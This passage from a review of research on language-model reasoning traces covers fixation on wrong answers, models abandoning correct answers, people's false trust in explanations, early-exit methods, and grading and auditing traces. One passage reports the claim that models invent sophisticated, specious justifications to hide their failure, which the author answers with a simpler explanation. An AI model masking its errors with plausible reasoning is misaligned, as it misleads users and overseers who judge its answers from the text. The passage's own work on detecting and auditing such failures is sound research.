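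In *The Image Still Has a Say*, Pan, Xu and Shen (2026) took image-based multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered wrongly and scored the options at five points in its reasoning. Before any reasoning, the correct option scored slightly higher on average than the wrong option the model eventually chose, 0.285 to 0.268. A quarter of the way through, the wrong option led by 0.285 to 0.266, and it stayed ahead to the end.

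Early fixation was less common than these averages suggest. The wrong option had taken a lasting lead by the halfway point in only 33.8% of the individual traces that ended in an error.

A trace that is lost for the ordinary model can sometimes be recovered by a small change in how the model reads its input. Pan and colleagues kept the reasoning fixed and replaced the image with a blank, blurred or unrelated one. At the end of the reasoning, the real image added 0.074 to the correct option's score and only 0.015 to the wrong option's. They then shifted some of the model's attention from the text to relevant parts of the image while it wrote its answer. This corrected 7% to 18% of the wrong answers, depending on the benchmark, and made 1% to 3% of the right ones wrong.

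### Derivations that look valid

In their Countdown study, Guan and colleagues sorted the failed attempts by what went wrong. At every level of difficulty, 57% to 68% were "specious reasoning", meaning derivations that look coherent but contain a subtle error, such as an arithmetic slip or a number used twice. The false claim to have reached 0.3 is an example. Another 30% to 40% kept proposing new attempts endlessly. The share that repeated the same steps in a loop fell from 13% to 2% as the puzzles got harder.

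The researchers interpret this shift as models inventing more sophisticated justifications to hide their failure. A simpler explanation is that harder puzzles involve more numbers, so there are more chances to make a mistake.

Anyone can check a Countdown solution by evaluating the final expression, but many questions have no such test, so the reader has to judge the answer from the text. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured how well people do this. They showed high-school graduates difficult entrance-exam problems in mathematics and science, with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgment. The supporting text differed across five groups of 25 people.

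| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Full trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

(The last column follows from other rates in the paper.)

In Palod and colleagues' data, traces mainly helped people accept right answers, which is a more favorable result than their conclusion that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Traces didn't help people reject wrong answers, and people still accepted more than half of those. They accepted the smallest share of wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides, but each percentage rests on fewer than 100 judgments, so a gap of six points could be chance.

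People may also judge a model's reasoning by its answer. In an experiment with deliberately flawed reasoning, *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that trust depended mostly on whether participants agreed with the model's answer.

### Right answers that a model abandons

Some traces that end with a wrong answer would have given the right one if stopped earlier. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every line of each trace and graded it. On AIME 2025, Qwen3's final answer was right in 58.3% of traces, but at least one forced answer was right in 91.7%. On GPQA, the figures were 55.8% and 77.9%.

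In one geometry problem, a model's forced answer was 65°, which was correct. The model then worked out that 2*x* = 23° and concluded that *x* = 61°. In a food web problem, a model answered correctly that krill would decline if gulls disappeared, then switched to herring, although by its own explanation herring would increase.

Luck accounts for some of the gap, as it did with the answer-key oracle described earlier, because Qwen3's AIME traces averaged 372 lines and each line gave another chance to hit the right answer. Caldarella and colleagues report that, on questions with images, models abandoned right answers more often when the question was open-ended than when it was multiple-choice (24% against 11%). Guessing alone would tend to produce the opposite pattern. But Nguyen and colleagues found in their audit that reversals were only slightly above chance. Models do abandon right answers,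 though probably in fewer than the one-third of AIME traces that the forced answers imply.

A wrong final answer doesn't show that every earlier prefix was unrecoverable. A different continuation may succeed even without a correct intermediate answer, as *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* found when resampling from just before an error.

A trace can have a low continuation value even when its forced answer is correct. This happens when the model would nearly always replace that answer with a wrong one if it kept going. Stopping early is better than restarting in this case, because it returns the correct answer, which a restart would discard.

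### What stopping does to the record

An aborted trace has no ending, so nobody can tell whether the abort was false without letting the trace continue. If the software starts a new attempt after each abort and saves only the one it returns, a reader can't see the attempts that were stopped before it. Operators who want to audit the system later need to keep the stopped prefixes, the detector's scores and the reason for each stop.

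Early exit returns an answer, but with less reasoning behind it. Nguyen and colleagues had a judge model, DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, score from 10 to 100 how well the reasoning in each trace supported its answer. The table compares full traces with traces shortened by DEER, one of the gentler early-exit methods.

| Model and benchmark | Wrong answers, full trace | Right answers, full trace | Right answers, DEER |
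|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA | 43.6 | 85.2 | 66.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, programming | 77.2 | 88.4 | 82.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, TruthfulQA | 73.4 | 88.8 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, GPQA | 47.3 | 92.2 | 87.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, programming | 70.5 | 93.8 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, TruthfulQA | 80.5 | 93.7 | 66.7 |

On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, Qwen3.5-9B's wrong answers from full traces looked better supported than its right answers from shortened ones. The judge had reference information for each question, and a reader without it would probably find right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

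Full traces can also give weak support for their answers. Among those that scored below 50, the judge found that the reasoning contradicted the final answer in 49% and lacked a sufficient derivation in 36%. The right answers in the last two columns may also come from different questions, which could explain some of the drop.

### Grading, auditing and training on traces

A long trace is mostly a sign that the problem was hard. Bulut found that a score based only on problem difficulty predicted the outcomes of 192,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces with an AUROC of 0.873. A reconstruction of a published probe scored 0.849 across problems but 0.496, no better than chance, between attempts at the same problem. Among attempts at one problem, unusual length is a weak sign of failure, as the experiments with word limits suggested. Graders should check the answer wherever they can, by evaluating the expression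 or running the code, and give no credit for length or visible self-checking.

The last error that a model or a judge mentions may have come long after the answer was lost, or may have done no harm. Subhnil and colleagues note that correct traces can contain flawed steps too, so finding a flaw doesn't establish that it decided the outcome. Auditors can test a suspected step more directly by comparing rollouts from just before and just after it.

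Those rollouts need a control for the token limit. Bulut compared continuing from a prefix of *t* tokens, with *B* more allowed, against a fresh attempt with the same total:

advantage = success rate from the prefix with *B* more tokens − success rate from scratch with *t* + *B* tokens

Only 1 of 178 model-problem pairs met the criteria for a prefix worth much more than a fresh start. Many apparent breakthroughs merely marked the point where the rest of the solution first fit within *B* tokens. An apparent loss can also result from this token limit.

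Auditors with access to the model can also use signals that aren't in the trace's text. Islah and colleagues grouped failed problems by the token probabilities in their traces, and retrying solved 40% of the problems in one group and 65% in another. Subhnil and colleagues added features computed from the model's activations to help separate capability gaps from PITs, which raised AUROC by 0.055 for the larger of their two models. Both improvements are modest, and neither method identifies the step at which a trace failed.

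Traces full of redundant checks can still be good training data. Kang and colleagues trained two models on correct traces cut at the first candidate answer or at the sixth, with the same number of training tokens. The longer traces raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points more, but nearly all of that came from better first answers, with later corrections contributing only 0.3 points. A developer who wants a model to repair its mistakes would do better to train it on recovery directly, as Kim and colleagues did.

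When a model is trained on failed traces, penalizing every step of a PIT discourages the sound steps before the answer was lost as well as the error. Continuation values can show which steps are at fault, but estimating them takes a lot of compute.
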